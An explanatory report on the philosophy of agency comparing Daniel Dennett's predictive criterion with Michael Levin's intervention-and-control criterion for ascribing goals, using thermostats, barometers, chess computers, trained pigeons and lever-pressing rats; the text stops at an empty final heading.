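# Prediction or Intervention: Two Criteria for Ascribing Agency

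## What it means to ascribe goals, and how predicting differs from intervening

Ascribing a goal to a system means describing it by what it is trying to bring about. People routinely do this with one another and with animals. They also do it with plants, machines and clumps of cells, though it is much less clear that they should. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that such a description is justified when it lets people predict reliably what the system will do. The biologist Michael Levin holds that it is justified when it gives them the best prediction and control of the system, above all when it leads someone to a way of changing the system that nobody would otherwise have tried. Levin presents his criterion as a variant of Dennett's. A very simple machine is a useful first case for asking whether a system can meet one criterion but not the other.

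### One thermostat, two descriptions

An engineer might say that a thermostat switches the boiler on when the room falls below 20 degrees, while a householder might say that it tries to keep the room at 20. Both correctly describe what the thermostat does on an ordinary winter's day.

The engineer has given a mechanism-level model, which describes a system by its parts and the rules they follow, without mentioning goals. According to an article on mechanistic explanation in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, such a description includes the component parts, what they do, and how they fit together in space and time. For an old-fashioned thermostat, it would include a metal strip that bends as it cools, a contact that the bent strip closes, and a wire from the contact to the boiler.

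The householder has given a goal-level model, which describes the same system in terms of what it is trying to bring about and what information it has. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett uses both to explain the behavior of a thermostat set to 65 degrees Fahrenheit in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993). On his account, it closed the switch at noon because it perceived that the temperature was below 65, wanted it to be at 65, and thought that closing the switch was the way to raise it. We couldn't predict this from the want alone, because a thing that wants a warm room but doesn't know that the room is cold, or doesn't know how to warm it, might do anything.

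A plain electric fire warms a room, but nobody is tempted to say that it is trying to. The thermostat differs because it has feedback. Heat from the boiler changes the temperature at the sensor, and that temperature controls whether the boiler runs. A feedback system's set-point is the stored target value towards which it corrects itself, here the 20 on the dial. Levin (2022), in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, describes the set-points of simple circuits like this one as encoding "goal states". The engineer describes the 20 as the threshold of a switch, while the householder describes it as the room temperature the device works towards.

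Bennett would object to the householder's goal talk, because he thought such talk legitimate only when it brings together behaviour that no single mechanical rule covers. Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles and draws them to its mouth whenever it detects a trace of a certain chemical. That rule fully explains the behaviour, and "it wants food" adds nothing. But if many different sights and smells set an animal going after food in many different ways, those episodes may share only the fact that each tends to end in a meal, and then ascribing the goal adds something. The thermostat has one rule, so Bennett would not ascribe a goal to it. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, did count the thermostat, though he thought it about as degenerate a case as could hold anyone's attention for more than a moment.

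The thermostat still appears often in this literature, probably for a reason the computer scientist John McCarthy gave in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). Mental terms are easiest to apply to machines whose structure we know, such as thermostats, but most useful for things whose structure we hardly know. The thermostat is therefore a good example for clarifying the terms but a poor test of whether ascribing goals is worthwhile.

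### Watching the needle and forcing it

A fall in air pressure causes both the drop in a barometer's needle and the storm that arrives a little later. A low reading is therefore good grounds for expecting a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand does not change the weather. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* credits the example to a 1969 work by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey.)

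In probability notation, P(storm | low reading) is the probability of a storm given that somebody has observed a low reading, and P(storm | do(low reading)) is the probability given that somebody has made the reading low. The computer scientist Judea Pearl coined the "do" symbol, which he first wrote as "Set". It stands for intervening, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) defines as setting a variable by a process that overrides its usual causes and leaves every other causal process alone. Intervening on the barometer means cutting the link from air pressure to the needle, pinning the needle at "low", and leaving the link from air pressure to storms as it was.

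Suppose, for illustration, that air pressure is low on one day in five, that the needle follows it perfectly, and that storms come on 70% of low-pressure days and 5% of other days. An observed low reading then means low pressure, so P(storm | low reading) is 0.7. Forcing the needle low gives no information about the pressure, so P(storm | do(low reading)) is still the storm rate over all days, 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.18. If storms came on every low-pressure day and on no others, the two probabilities would be 1 and 0.2. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof of this limiting case for any common cause, where the observed probability is 1 and the probability under intervention is the probability of the common cause.

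Not every act of forcing counts as an intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an experimenter who looks up the air pressure and sets the dial to match. The dial still agrees with the weather, so the experimenter learns nothing about what the dial does. Using a randomising device to set the dial would avoid this problem. A different problem arises when the act affects the outcome other than through the variable being set. A patient given a useless drug may recover through the placebo effect of swallowing it, and the experimenter may credit the drug's chemistry. Biologists who use a drug to change an animal's body face a harder version of this problem, since most drugs have more than one effect.

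With barometers all this is close to common sense. With feedback systems it is not, and these are the systems to which people most want to ascribe goals. Imagine a house in which each kilowatt of heating raises the indoor temperature 5 degrees above the outdoor temperature. If T is the room's temperature, O the outdoor temperature and H the heating in kilowatts, averaged over an hour or so, then

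T = O + 5H.

With a thermostat set to 20 degrees, the heating uses 4 kilowatts when it is 0 degrees outside and 2 kilowatts when it is 10. Someone who had never seen a boiler could read a winter's log of these figures and find that the room stayed at 20 whether the heating ran high or low, so the heating would seem to make no difference to the room. They would also find that the heating followed the outdoor temperature almost perfectly, although the thermostat has no sensor outdoors.

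Both appearances are misleading, and neither is specific to this example. *When causation does not imply correlation* (Kennaway, 2015) shows that control systems in general produce correlations indistinguishable from zero between variables with a strong causal connection, and can produce very high correlations between variables with no direct connection. The pattern persists when the system's parameters change, because it results from the system holding something constant against disturbances.

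Suppose we intervene by disconnecting the thermostat on a 10-degree day and forcing the heating to 4 kilowatts. The room warms to 30 degrees, although in the log it was always at 20 when the heating ran at 4 kilowatts. Under do(4 kilowatts), the room reaches 20 only if it is 0 degrees outside. "It keeps the room at 20" summarized the log very well, but it doesn't help a forecaster predict the temperature when the boiler is forced, unless the forecaster also knows that the thermostat no longer controls the boiler.

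### Three ways to interfere with a thermostat

Forcing the boiler on or off breaks the feedback loop. We learn more about goals from interventions that leave the loop running, and three of these matter for the rest of this report.

An experimenter can disturb what the system seems to hold steady. If someone lights a 1-kilowatt stove in the room on a freezing day, the boiler's output drops from 4 kilowatts to 3 and the room stays at 20°C. Had the boiler stayed at 4 kilowatts, the room would have warmed to 25°C. The householder can predict this without knowing anything about stoves. A goal-level model is attractive because it gives the same forecast for stoves, crowds of guests and sunshine through the window.

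Disturbances also show exactly what the system holds steady. If a hot lamp is placed beside the sensor, the boiler stays off while the room goes cold. The thermostat holds the temperature at its sensor at 20 degrees, which usually matches the temperature of the room. The householder can still keep the goal-level model, because it describes the thermostat's information as well as its goal. On that model, the thermostat is still trying for 20 degrees, but the lamp has given it wrong information about the room.

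Changing the effects of the system's actions is a harsher test. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) imagine altering the heater so that it cools the room. In the house above, this changes the 5 in the equation to −5. When the sensor falls below 20, the switch closes, the unit blows cold air, the sensor falls further, and the switch stays closed. On a freezing day, at 4 kilowatts, the equation gives a room temperature of 20 below zero. On a 30-degree day, when cooling would help, the sensor reads above 20 and the unit never comes on. Kenton and colleagues observe that the thermostat does not adapt, though its designers would probably have built it differently had they known the heater would cool the room. Their proposed formal test of agency depends on this kind of adaptation.

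The householder has more trouble predicting what happens here than in the lamp case. Anyone who assumes that the thermostat will find out what its switch does, and act accordingly, will predict wrongly. The goal-level model can still predict correctly, but only by ascribing to the thermostat a belief that closing the switch warms the room, which it would keep however cold the room became. Dennett illustrated the same limitation in another way. He pointed out that the control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were attached to different sensors and outputs, because nothing in it concerns heat in particular. A system with richer senses and more ways of acting changes internally when its surroundings change, and then works properly in the new conditions.

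The remaining intervention is to change the stored target itself. If someone turns the dial to 17, the boiler stays off until the room has cooled, then runs as needed to keep it there. Getting the same result by controlling the boiler directly would take 3.4 kilowatts on a freezing day and 1.4 on a 10-degree day, so somebody would have to watch the weather and know the house, which the dial makes unnecessary. Levin emphasizes that controlling such a circuit requires knowing how to read and write its set-point, but not how the circuit will then reach it. A variable that an experimenter can reach and set is a handle. A set-point, where one exists and is accessible, is an unusually good handle because the system itself makes the adjustments needed to reach the target.

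If a thermostat is set to 20 degrees and a lamp warms its sensor by 3 degrees without warming the room, the thermostat holds the sensor at 20 and the room settles at 17. The room would also settle at 17 with no lamp and the dial set to 17, and in both cases it would return to 17 after a stove or frost disturbed it. The room's temperature therefore doesn't show whether someone changed the thermostat's target or the information it receives. We can check the dial on a thermostat, but a living tissue may have no dial, so anyone who reports having rewritten its goal needs some way to rule out having changed only the information it receives.

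### The two criteria

Under Dennett's predictive criterion, we ascribe goals to a system to the extent that a goal-level model predicts its behaviour well for the effort spent. The behaviour must be "reliably and voluminously predictable" from what Dennett called the intentional stance, which means treating the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

Under Levin's intervention criterion, we ascribe goals to a system to the extent that a goal-level model yields better ways of changing the system's behaviour than rival models do. This wording is sharper than Levin's own. He asks which model gives the most efficient prediction and control, so the criterion is named for what he emphasises, though he still considers both.

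The thermostat example doesn't show whether a goal-level model can pass one of these criteria and fail the other. The engineer's rule is about as short as the householder's goal and predicts at least as well. The engineer's model also includes the dial, as the screw that moves the switch's threshold, so the householder's model offers no intervention that the engineer's lacks. The barometer shows that something can be excellent for prediction and useless for control, but a needle reading is not a goal-level model. We would need further argument to show that a model built from goals and information could also predict well and be useless for control. It is at least conceivable, too, that a goal-level model could predict badly overall and still lead an experimenter to an intervention that everyone else had missed.

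The dispute is over when we are right to ascribe goals, not over consciousness. A person could accept that a thermostat has a goal on either criterion without supposing that it feels the cold. Levin says he is concerned mostly with cognitive function, not experience. He also ties sentience to goal-directed activity, but that is a further thesis, and someone who rejects it can still use either criterion.

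## Dennett's view: a system has goals if ascribing them predicts what it does

The case for the predictive criterion rests on systems too complicated for an engineer to keep in mind all at once. A thermostat is simple enough to predict without ascribing goals to it. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) used the example of a chess-playing computer and asked how someone playing against it could work out its next move.

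### Three ways to predict a chess computer

The player could treat the computer as a physical object, find out the state of every circuit, and use the laws of nature to calculate which move it will print. Dennett called this the physical stance. It would work in principle, but there are too many variables for a person to do the calculation. In practice, people use the physical stance for breakdowns. For example, they can predict that an unplugged computer won't move without knowing any chess.

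From the design stance, the player ignores the circuits and works through the program's instructions, assuming that each part does its job. People similarly expect an alarm clock to ring at the time it is set for, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. Dennett thought that by 1971 the best chess programs had become too complex for even their designers to predict this way.

From the intentional stance, the player ignores the program too and asks which move would be most reasonable given the computer's goals (checkmate, winning pieces, defending its own), its constraints (the rules of chess) and its information (where the pieces stand, and perhaps something about its opponent).

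Suppose the computer's bishop can take the player's knight, but doing so would let the player win a rook two moves later. A knight is usually counted as worth three pawns and a rook five, so the computer would end up two pawns down. The player assumes that the computer wants to win material and knows the position, and so predicts that it will leave the knight alone. This prediction takes only a little reasoning, and the player doesn't need to look at the computer's code. The prediction might change if the computer had a record showing that this player rarely looks ahead, because it could then expect the player to miss the chance to win the rook.

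Predicting this way saves the player nearly all the work, but the prediction is no longer certain. A typical position offers about thirty legal moves, and Dennett thought perhaps half a dozen were worth considering, so the player can often only shorten the list. The prediction fails if the program has a weakness that leads it to blunder, or if the player isn't good enough to find the best move. The second problem matters more now that chess programs beat every human. Someone facing a modern program can be almost certain of losing, even though they will seldom guess its next move.

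Dennett considered this vagueness about detail a strength, because it lets people chain predictions together. If the US Secretary of State announced that he was a paid KGB agent, anyone could predict, without knowing the exact words people would use, that the President would meet the Cabinet and dismiss the Secretary, that newspapers would run editorials about it, and that readers would write letters about the editorials. No usable extension of physics or biology would produce that forecast.

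The physical stance produces a mechanism-level model, and the intentional stance produces a goal-level model. The design stance has features of both, because it describes parts and rules but relies on what each part is for. It is closer to the mechanism level, since it does not require the machine as a whole to have a goal.

### Why predictability is supposed to be enough

Someone could accept all this and still ask whether the computer *really* wants to win. In 1971 Dennett put that question aside, pointing out that people do the same calculation and get the same prediction whether they call what they ascribe "beliefs" or "belief-analogues". Ten years later, *True Believers* made the stronger claim that anything reliably and voluminously predictable in this way is a believer in the fullest sense, and that there is nothing more to being one.

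Dennett's argument starts from how we ascribe beliefs and desires to each other. We assume that people believe the truths that matter to them and that their experience has made available. If a man watched someone load a gun and later says he didn't know it was loaded, we don't believe him. We also assume that people want survival, food, comfort and an absence of pain, and whatever they think will get them these things. We make exceptions for false beliefs and strange desires, but each exception needs an explanation. We can do all this without examining what happens inside anyone's head. Dennett thought that any attempt to separate the systems that really have beliefs from those we merely find it useful to describe that way would either never end or end in an arbitrary decision.

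This test is harder to pass than it sounds, because of the word "voluminously". A thermostat supports a handful of predictions. A person supports thousands, many of them about situations that nobody has seen that person in before. A system can keep meeting such predictions only if it has enough internal organisation to register changes in its surroundings and respond suitably. Dennett therefore held that the test severely constrains what goes on inside a believer, though it doesn't specify the machinery. (Critics have looked for exceptions, such as puppets and lookup tables that would behave just like believers.)

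The more immediate worry is that the test excludes nothing. Dennett raised it himself, using the lectern in the room where he was speaking as his example. Suppose the lectern believes that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does.

Dennett replied that ascribing a belief and a desire to the lectern gives us no predictive power that we didn't already have. We knew the lectern would do nothing, and we made up a belief and a desire to fit. With the chess computer, we don't know the move beforehand, and reasoning about its goals may be the only practical way to predict it. The criterion therefore requires a goal-level model to predict better, *for the effort spent*, than the predictor could without it.

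A cleverer predictor can predict more systems without ascribing goals to them. If only systems that we can't predict otherwise have goals, then whether something has goals seems to depend on how clever we are. Dennett agreed that it would be intolerable for a person to be a believer from one observer's point of view but not from a cleverer observer's. He answered that people are free to take up the intentional stance or not, but how well it would work if they did is an objective fact.

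### The Martian physicists

The philosopher Robert Nozick had suggested an extreme version of this worry, in which hypothetical Martians find human beings as simple as engineers find thermostats. The Martians see Wall Street as a cloud of particles and can calculate days ahead what ink marks will record the closing Dow Jones average, without needing to suppose that any broker wants anything.

Dennett argued that these Martians would still be missing something real. When a broker orders 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians predict the exact movements of his fingers on the phone and vibrations of his vocal cords. But he could have used other words, or another broker could have placed the order, and the effect on the market would have been the same. A Martian who doesn't know this can't tell which details mattered.

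The Martians could repeat the calculation for each variation and find that the market ends up in the same state. But to summarize this result, they would have to group together physically very different events whose only common feature is that they are orders for 500 shares. That grouping is the pattern Dennett says they lacked.

He then imagined a Martian and an Earthling competing to predict what happens next. They hear Mrs Gardner answer the phone in her kitchen, ask the caller whether he is coming home within the hour with his boss, and tell him to pick up some wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will arrive within an hour and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but only after computing a vast number of interactions, including the braking that prevents a collision at a junction five miles away. The Earthling's success looks like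 magic to the Martian, who can't see how anyone could know from one side of a phone call that the man who got out to buy the wine would get back in.

Dennett admitted that the story has a flaw, since a Martian who bets against an Earthling is already treating one human being as having beliefs. Someone in his Oxford audience pointed out a second flaw, which is that the Martian could include the Earthling in its physical calculations and work out the words of the Earthling's prediction. Dennett accepted this, but said the Martian would still be baffled that something with so little information about the traffic had produced a true sentence about the car.

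The story gives good support to the claim that the patterns don't depend on the observer's limitations. The Earthling predicted correctly with very little information because the outcome depended on the caller's plan and hardly at all on most of what the Martian computed, and that would be true whoever was watching. The story gives weaker support to the claim that prediction is the reason to ascribe goals, because the Martians by assumption predict perfectly without ascribing any. They don't know which changes would have made a difference.

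### Descriptions shorter than the data

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) gives a test for whether such patterns are real that doesn't mention minds. He bases it on the work of the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who defined a series as random when no description of it is shorter than the series itself. By Dennett's test, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a full copy, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

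Dennett illustrated this with frames of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, so the frame shows five black bars. Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. He then had a computer add noise, from 1% in the cleanest frame to 50% in the worst. The cleanest frame can be sent in fewer bits, as the rule for the bars and a list of the dots that break it.

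The saving shrinks quickly as noise increases. It takes 10 bits to pick out one dot among 900. At 1% noise there are about nine exceptions, which cost 90 bits. At 10% there are about ninety, and the plain list costs as much as the full copy. Cleverer codes do better. If each dot has a probability p of being the wrong colour, the lowest possible average cost of recording the exceptions is about 900 × H(p) bits, where

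H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

This comes to 73 bits at 1% noise, 422 at 10%, 730 at 25% and 823 at 33%. At 50% it reaches 900, and no pattern remains. The philosopher Tyler Millhouse's six checkerboard images, which Geometry Matters reproduces, show the same effect. Each takes 65 kilobytes uncompressed, but as the noise increases, the compressed files grow from 1 kilobyte to 19, 30, 46, 58 and 65.

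A predictor needs only a rule that is right often enough, not the list of exceptions. Dennett imagines two people betting on the next dot. Jones uses the simple bars and accepts that he will lose a third of his bets. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise and loses only 5%, but he has to work much harder on each bet. At even odds and a pound a bet, Jones makes an average of 34 pence a bet and Brown makes 90. Jones comes out ahead if he can place three bets in the time Brown needs for one. Both patterns are real, and which is better to use depends on how serious a mistake would be and how much time the predictor has. The predictive criterion is loose in the same way, because it doesn't fix how much extra effort a gain in accuracy is worth.

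Dennett used the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, to show how goals can be ascribed to patterns of simple cells. The game is a grid of cells, each on or off. At each step, a cell's next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. If two are on, the cell stays as it is; if three are on, it will be on; otherwise it will be off. Anyone who applies this rule can predict the whole grid perfectly. Some groups of cells nevertheless behave like moving objects, such as the five-cell "glider", and in principle someone could build a working computer out of them and have it play chess against itself.

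The writer William Poundstone estimated that a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would take about 10¹³ cells. Following that many cells through 300,000 ticks, one cell at a time, takes 3 × 10¹⁸ steps, or about a century at a billion steps a second. Someone who has recognised the machine as a chess player can guess its next move in a minute or two. The guess may be wrong, because the program may play badly or stray debris may wreck the machine. Everyone in this example knows the physics perfectly, as the Martians do, yet predicting the move from the machine's goals still avoids almost all of that computation.

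That comparison leaves out the length of the scheme that maps streams of gliders to chess moves, which anyone would need before they could predict the next stream from the chess. Dennett similarly points out that a whole frame can be transmitted by calling it "F", but a system with a name for every possible 900-dot frame needs names up to 900 bits long. An interpretation scheme makes up for its length only if it supports many predictions, which is another reason to require voluminous ones. The lectern's imaginary desire supports one prediction, and takes longer to state than "it stays put".

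### Ordinary mistakes and rival readings

People often do things that a rational agent would not. Stephen Stich's *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011, first published some thirty years earlier) gives the example of a boy at a lemonade stand who hands him the wrong change. Dennett had written that when a prediction fails, we first look for missing information or unexpected desires, and only later doubt the person's rationality. Stich supposes that the boy isn't yet good at sums, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat a customer out of two cents. If only ideally rational systems count as intentional systems, no human being is one, and common sense predicts people better than the intentional stance does.

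Dennett's argument relied on the claim that natural selection makes creatures roughly rational. Stich objects that selection favours useful beliefs, which need not be true. An animal that falls ill once and afterwards treats every similar food as poisonous will have many false beliefs, but it may do very well if it has plenty else to eat.

In *Three Kinds of Intentional Psychology*, a later paper that Stich quotes, Dennett granted that we correct our predictions with generalisations learned from experience, but insisted that these add to a framework of what an agent ought to believe and want. This seems a good enough answer for prediction. "He's trying to give the right change, but he slips when he subtracts" is still mostly a goal-level model, just as the bars with a few exceptions are still bars. But Dennett had already said that as we find more failures of logic in a creature, predicting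 it from its beliefs and desires becomes increasingly cumbersome, until we give up and predict it from its design. Irrationality therefore limits how much a goal-level model can predict, but it doesn't make the criterion incoherent.

A goal-level model may also predict well without showing which goal the system has. Bennett asks whether a monkey that gives an alarm call wants its companions to believe that there is a leopard nearby, or just to climb a tree. If they always climb a tree, the two goals give the same predictions. He would test both models over a wider range of circumstances, looking for occasions when the others could use the news about the leopard in some different way, and see whether the monkey still calls. Bennett agrees with Dennett that if no evidence could distinguish between two beliefs, there is no hidden fact about which one the animal has, but he thinks that the structure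 of behaviour gives interpreters more guidance than Dennett allowed.

Dennett thought that in some cases even a complete record would not settle which interpretation of a person is right. Suppose Brown and Jones interpret a woman called Ella differently, and both predict her well over the years. Brown's interpretation implies that she will kill herself, and Jones's implies that she won't. If she does, Jones may attribute his failed prediction to noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order the steak or the lobster. Dennett held that there might be no further fact that makes one of them right about what she really believed and wanted.

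This is consistent, but hard to accept as advice. A friend who trusted Brown's interpretation would go to Ella's house that evening, while one who trusted Jones's would stay at home. A simple tally of correct and incorrect predictions counts the steak and the suicide equally. Dennett did say that the danger of a mistake affects which pattern to use, so the friends could give the suicide more weight. But then the choice between the two models depends partly on how someone intends to use them.

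### Moving the bar

The intentional stance predicts what a system will do when somebody interferes with it, as well as when somebody only watches. Dennett used a prediction of the first kind in 1971 against the behaviourist psychologist B. F. Skinner, who wanted laws connecting stimuli to responses with no mention of beliefs or desires. In Dennett's example, a mouse has learned to take exactly four steps forward and press a bar with its nose to get food. A mouse that had learned only a sequence of movements should jab at the air if someone moved the bar an inch further away. Dennett expects the mouse to take a fifth step. It took four steps in every earlier trial, so the goal-level model does more here than summarise those trials.

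A behaviourist could say that the mouse has learned to produce an effect, the bar going down, by whatever movements it takes. Dennett answered with a human subject who has learned to press the button under the longer of two pictures. Show this person the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make one of two equal lines look longer, and the choice will follow how long the lines look. To predict that, we need to know what information the person has, which may be false. (We go on ascribing beliefs to a mouse, Dennett notes, after tricking it into a false one.)

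The Martian story relied on the same kind of stability. Dennett wrote that patterns in human affairs impose themselves with great vigour, "absorbing physical perturbations". If the shop nearest Mrs Gardner's house had been shut, the caller would probably have bought the wine somewhere else. In a footnote to *Real Patterns*, Dennett says that anyone who finds a predictive pattern of this sort has found a causal power, which experimenters can test by manipulating variables. His example is a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window. Changing its colour or lettering should affect the size of the crowd less than changing what passers-by can understand from it, so the same sign should work better in New York, where more passers-by can read it, than in Tokyo.

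Some of Dennett's examples are practical advice. He says we can design better traps by thinking about what an animal knows and prefers. An electrician told him that lightning always "wants" the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into a worse one, so you can protect a water pump by giving the lightning a more obvious path. The advice is sound, although hardly anyone would say that lightning has desires. Dennett included it in what he called a motley assortment of serious and dubious ascriptions, so on his own view a useful intervention doesn't show that the goal talk behind it was more than a figure of speech.

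These interventions change a system's surroundings or what it can find out about them. For changes to the system itself, Dennett usually turned to the other stances. In his chess computer example, the computer's opponent takes the intentional stance, someone redesigning it takes the design stance, and someone repairing it takes the physical stance. An opponent who leaves a pawn as bait changes what the computer does, but only through the goals and information it already has.

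Dennett did see one use for goal talk in studying a system's insides, which was to help researchers find the mechanism. A scientist who calls a nerve impulse a "message" assumes that something in the brain can read it. Dennett called this taking out a loan of intelligence, which the scientist repays by finding parts that do the reader's work without understanding anything.

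## Levin's view: a system has goals if treating it that way gives better control

Dennett mostly left rebuilding and repairing a system to the physical and design stances. Levin, who trained as a computer engineer and now runs a biology laboratory, wants to treat systems as having goals for those jobs too. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, he argues that experimenters, rather than philosophers, have to settle how much agency a system has by trying out different ways of treating it. The right level is the one used in whichever model gives "the most efficient way of prediction and control".

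### Training a pigeon or wiring it up

Levin asks how someone could get a pigeon to tell videos of dancing from videos of martial arts, and to press a button accordingly. An engineer working from the bottom up would have to connect equipment to individual neurons, read what the bird was seeing, work out which kind of video it was, and stimulate other neurons to make the bird walk to the button and press it. In 2022, Levin thought this might be possible someday, but not in our lifetimes. A trainer can instead reward the pigeon for right answers, and people have trained animals for millennia without knowing how brains work.

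The trainer has to know that the pigeon wants grain, can see the videos and can learn from its mistakes, but not which movements distinguish a dancer from a fighter, because the pigeon learns that for itself. Levin describes this as offloading the computation onto the animal.

The example overstates the advantage of the goal-level model because it compares that model only with wiring up neurons. A behaviourist could train the same pigeon using the rule that animals do more of whatever has brought them food, which mentions no goals. So the example shows that it is useful to treat the pigeon as something that learns, but not that it is useful to ascribe wants to it.

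Rats that have to get all their food by pressing a lever make a better test. *Perceptual Control Theory* (Powers, Abbott and colleagues, 2011) describes experiments in which such rats ate 20 to 25 grams a day whether a gram took 20 presses or 1,000. That is 400 to 500 presses a day in the first case and at least 20,000 in the second. The behaviourist's rule alone predicts that a rat will press less when each press brings less food, but a rat that is trying to get its daily food should press more. To increase pressing, a trainer who followed the rule would therefore give more food per press, while one who ascribed a goal to the rat would give less and would succeed. A behaviourist can repair the rule by adding how hungry the rat is, but the rule then contains something very like a set-point.

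### A ratio without units

Levin states the general principle as a ratio, in words. For any way of dealing with a system, we compare

(prediction and control gained) / (effort and knowledge put in).

Levin uses this criterion to place systems on an "axis of persuadability", according to the kind of tool that works best for changing their behaviour. At one end is a mechanical clock, which people can change only by altering its parts, and this takes a lot of knowledge about how it works. With a thermostat, they only need to know how to read and write the set-point. With an animal, they can use rewards and punishments without knowing how it revises its goals in the light of experience. With a human being, they can use an argument. An experimenter who places a system too far towards the human end, for example by ascribing hopes and dreams to a thermostat, gains nothing by it. If they place it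 too far towards the clock, they have to manage details that the system could have managed for itself.

Levin attaches no units to the ratio where he states it, and gives no rule for adding effort to knowledge. He comes closest to ordinary units in the paper when he compares the sizes of goals by how far they extend in space and time. He says a rat can't work towards something that will happen two months from now in the next town. We can use this comparison to measure a goal only once we have ascribed it, so it doesn't help us judge whether ascribing it was worth the effort.

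In the Levin Lab's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which the lab revises as its views change, Levin answers the question of how to tell what level of cognition a system has by saying that "cognitive claims are just engineering protocol claims". To ascribe a level of cognition is to offer a list of procedures that work well for managing the system. This is a method of comparison, again without a scale of measurement. A 2020 paper by Erik Hoel and Levin does offer "a computational toolkit for optimal prediction and control", but it is about informative higher scales of description in biological systems. A higher-scale description need not mention goals (describing a gas by its pressure does not), so finding the best scale would not by itself show that a system has goals.

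In easy cases the missing units don't matter. Turning a thermostat's dial takes less effort and less knowledge than working the boiler by hand, so it is better however we weigh the two. The pigeon is also an easy case, as long as nobody can do the wiring.

Suppose, though, that somebody could. If mapping the neurons took 1,000 hours once, wiring then took an hour per bird, and training took 20 hours per bird, training would take less time for up to 52 pigeons and wiring would take less for any more than that. It would be odd for the number of pigeons someone wanted to teach to determine whether pigeons had goals.

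A ratio can also favour a method that takes little effort but hardly works. Suppose that one hour of training takes a pigeon from 50% correct, which is chance, to 60%, and that ten hours take it to 95%. The short course gains 10 percentage points an hour and the long one 4.5, but anyone who needed the pigeon's answers would choose the long one. Dennett's criterion has a similar gap, but Levin's is bigger because he has to trade off four quantities, while Dennett had only accuracy and effort.

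### A thermos, a ball and a mouse

A thermos flask keeps hot drinks hot and cold drinks cold, and in an old joke someone asks how it knows which to do. Levin argues that we shouldn't say the flask knows anything, because no model of its knowledge explains its behaviour better than basic thermodynamics does, or helps anyone build a better flask.

Suppose the temperature difference between a flask's contents and the room halves every 12 hours. In a room at 20 degrees, soup that starts at 80 will be at 50 after 12 hours, and iced water that starts at 0 will be at 10. One rule about heat leaking slowly through the flask's wall covers both cases. If someone stirs cold milk into the soup, the flask doesn't warm it back up.

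Levin contrasts a ball on a hill with a mouse on a hill. The ball follows the slope, so changing the slope will redirect it. Newton's laws predict its path, and would predict a dead mouse's path nearly as well. A live mouse's path depends much more on what it perceives and believes about the landscape than on the landscape itself. That suggests ways of redirecting the mouse that wouldn't work on a ball, such as leaving cheese in the next valley or the smell of a cat on the track.

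Levin defines a goal similarly in the lab's FAQ, writing that one exists whenever the tools of goal-based frameworks such as cybernetics (the study of feedback and control) give engineers "good traction on the system". The word is useful when an engineer can stop micromanaging part of a job because the system can be trusted to do it unattended.

Being able to leave a system alone isn't enough to give it a goal. People trust the thermos to keep their soup warm until lunch, but it has no goal because cybernetics doesn't help anyone control it. The thermos doesn't measure or correct anything, so it has no set-point to change. Levin does accept that a bowling ball rolling downhill has a goal of the most minimal kind.

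### From prediction to "pre-invention"

Levin calls his approach a variant of Dennett's intentional stance, and says the axis of persuadability makes the stance more explicit about the engineering that prediction and control require. Dennett's chess player baits the computer by using the goals it already has. Levin also wants to know whether someone could give the system a different goal, and what they would need to know to do that.

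He also thinks a good model should do more than predict. It should lead people to things they wouldn't otherwise have thought of, which he calls "pre-invention". In the lab's FAQ, this means how far a way of thinking helps people make new discoveries. Tufts University's *Frequently Asked Questions*, another version of the same page, has "novel research programs" instead. The difference matters because a research programme can run for years without producing a discovery. Pre-invention can count as evidence that a system has goals only if the new interventions work.

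The interventions also have to be novel, meaning that each follows from the model but did not follow from its rivals as they stood beforehand. The rivals' earlier versions are the ones that count because a rival can usually account for a result once somebody has obtained it. Levin makes this point when critics say that his lab's work on ion channels (pores that let charged particles through a cell's membrane) is ordinary bottom-up control.

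One of Levin's examples is gene regulatory networks, sets of genes that switch one another on and off. Biologists who think of such a network purely as a mechanism would change it by altering the DNA that controls its connections, or by adding and removing genes. Levin suggests trying to train it with a series of stimuli instead. Researchers had already found that computer models of these networks can learn associations, and he proposes that doctors might exploit this by timing pulses of a drug, for instance to keep a patient's cells from getting used to the drug. Because the learning took place in models, this new intervention was still only a proposal in 2022.

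Levin also says that over thirty years his laboratory has done experiments nobody else had done, because competing views did not suggest them. This is the right kind of evidence for his criterion, but it is difficult to check. Nobody wrote down in advance what the competing views would have suggested, and other laboratories' not having done an experiment doesn't show that their models couldn't have led them to it. A model can also prompt a good idea without being right, as when Dennett's electrician protected a water pump by thinking about what lightning "wants".

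More broadly, Levin argues that biologists are too reluctant to try goal-level models. They generally follow Morgan's Canon, the rule against ascribing mental capacities to an animal if something simpler will explain its behaviour. Levin calls this reluctance "teleophobia", and argues that the medical treatments missed because of it are easy to overlook. *There's Plenty of Room Right Here* (2023) also argues that overestimating a system's agency is no worse than underestimating it, because both make us less effective in dealing with the system.

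This is good advice about which experiments to try, because an experimenter who tries to train a clock will soon give up, while one who never tries to train a tissue won't find out whether it can be trained. It is less persuasive as advice about what to believe, since a model that was worth trying may still turn out to be wrong.

### Testing for a target

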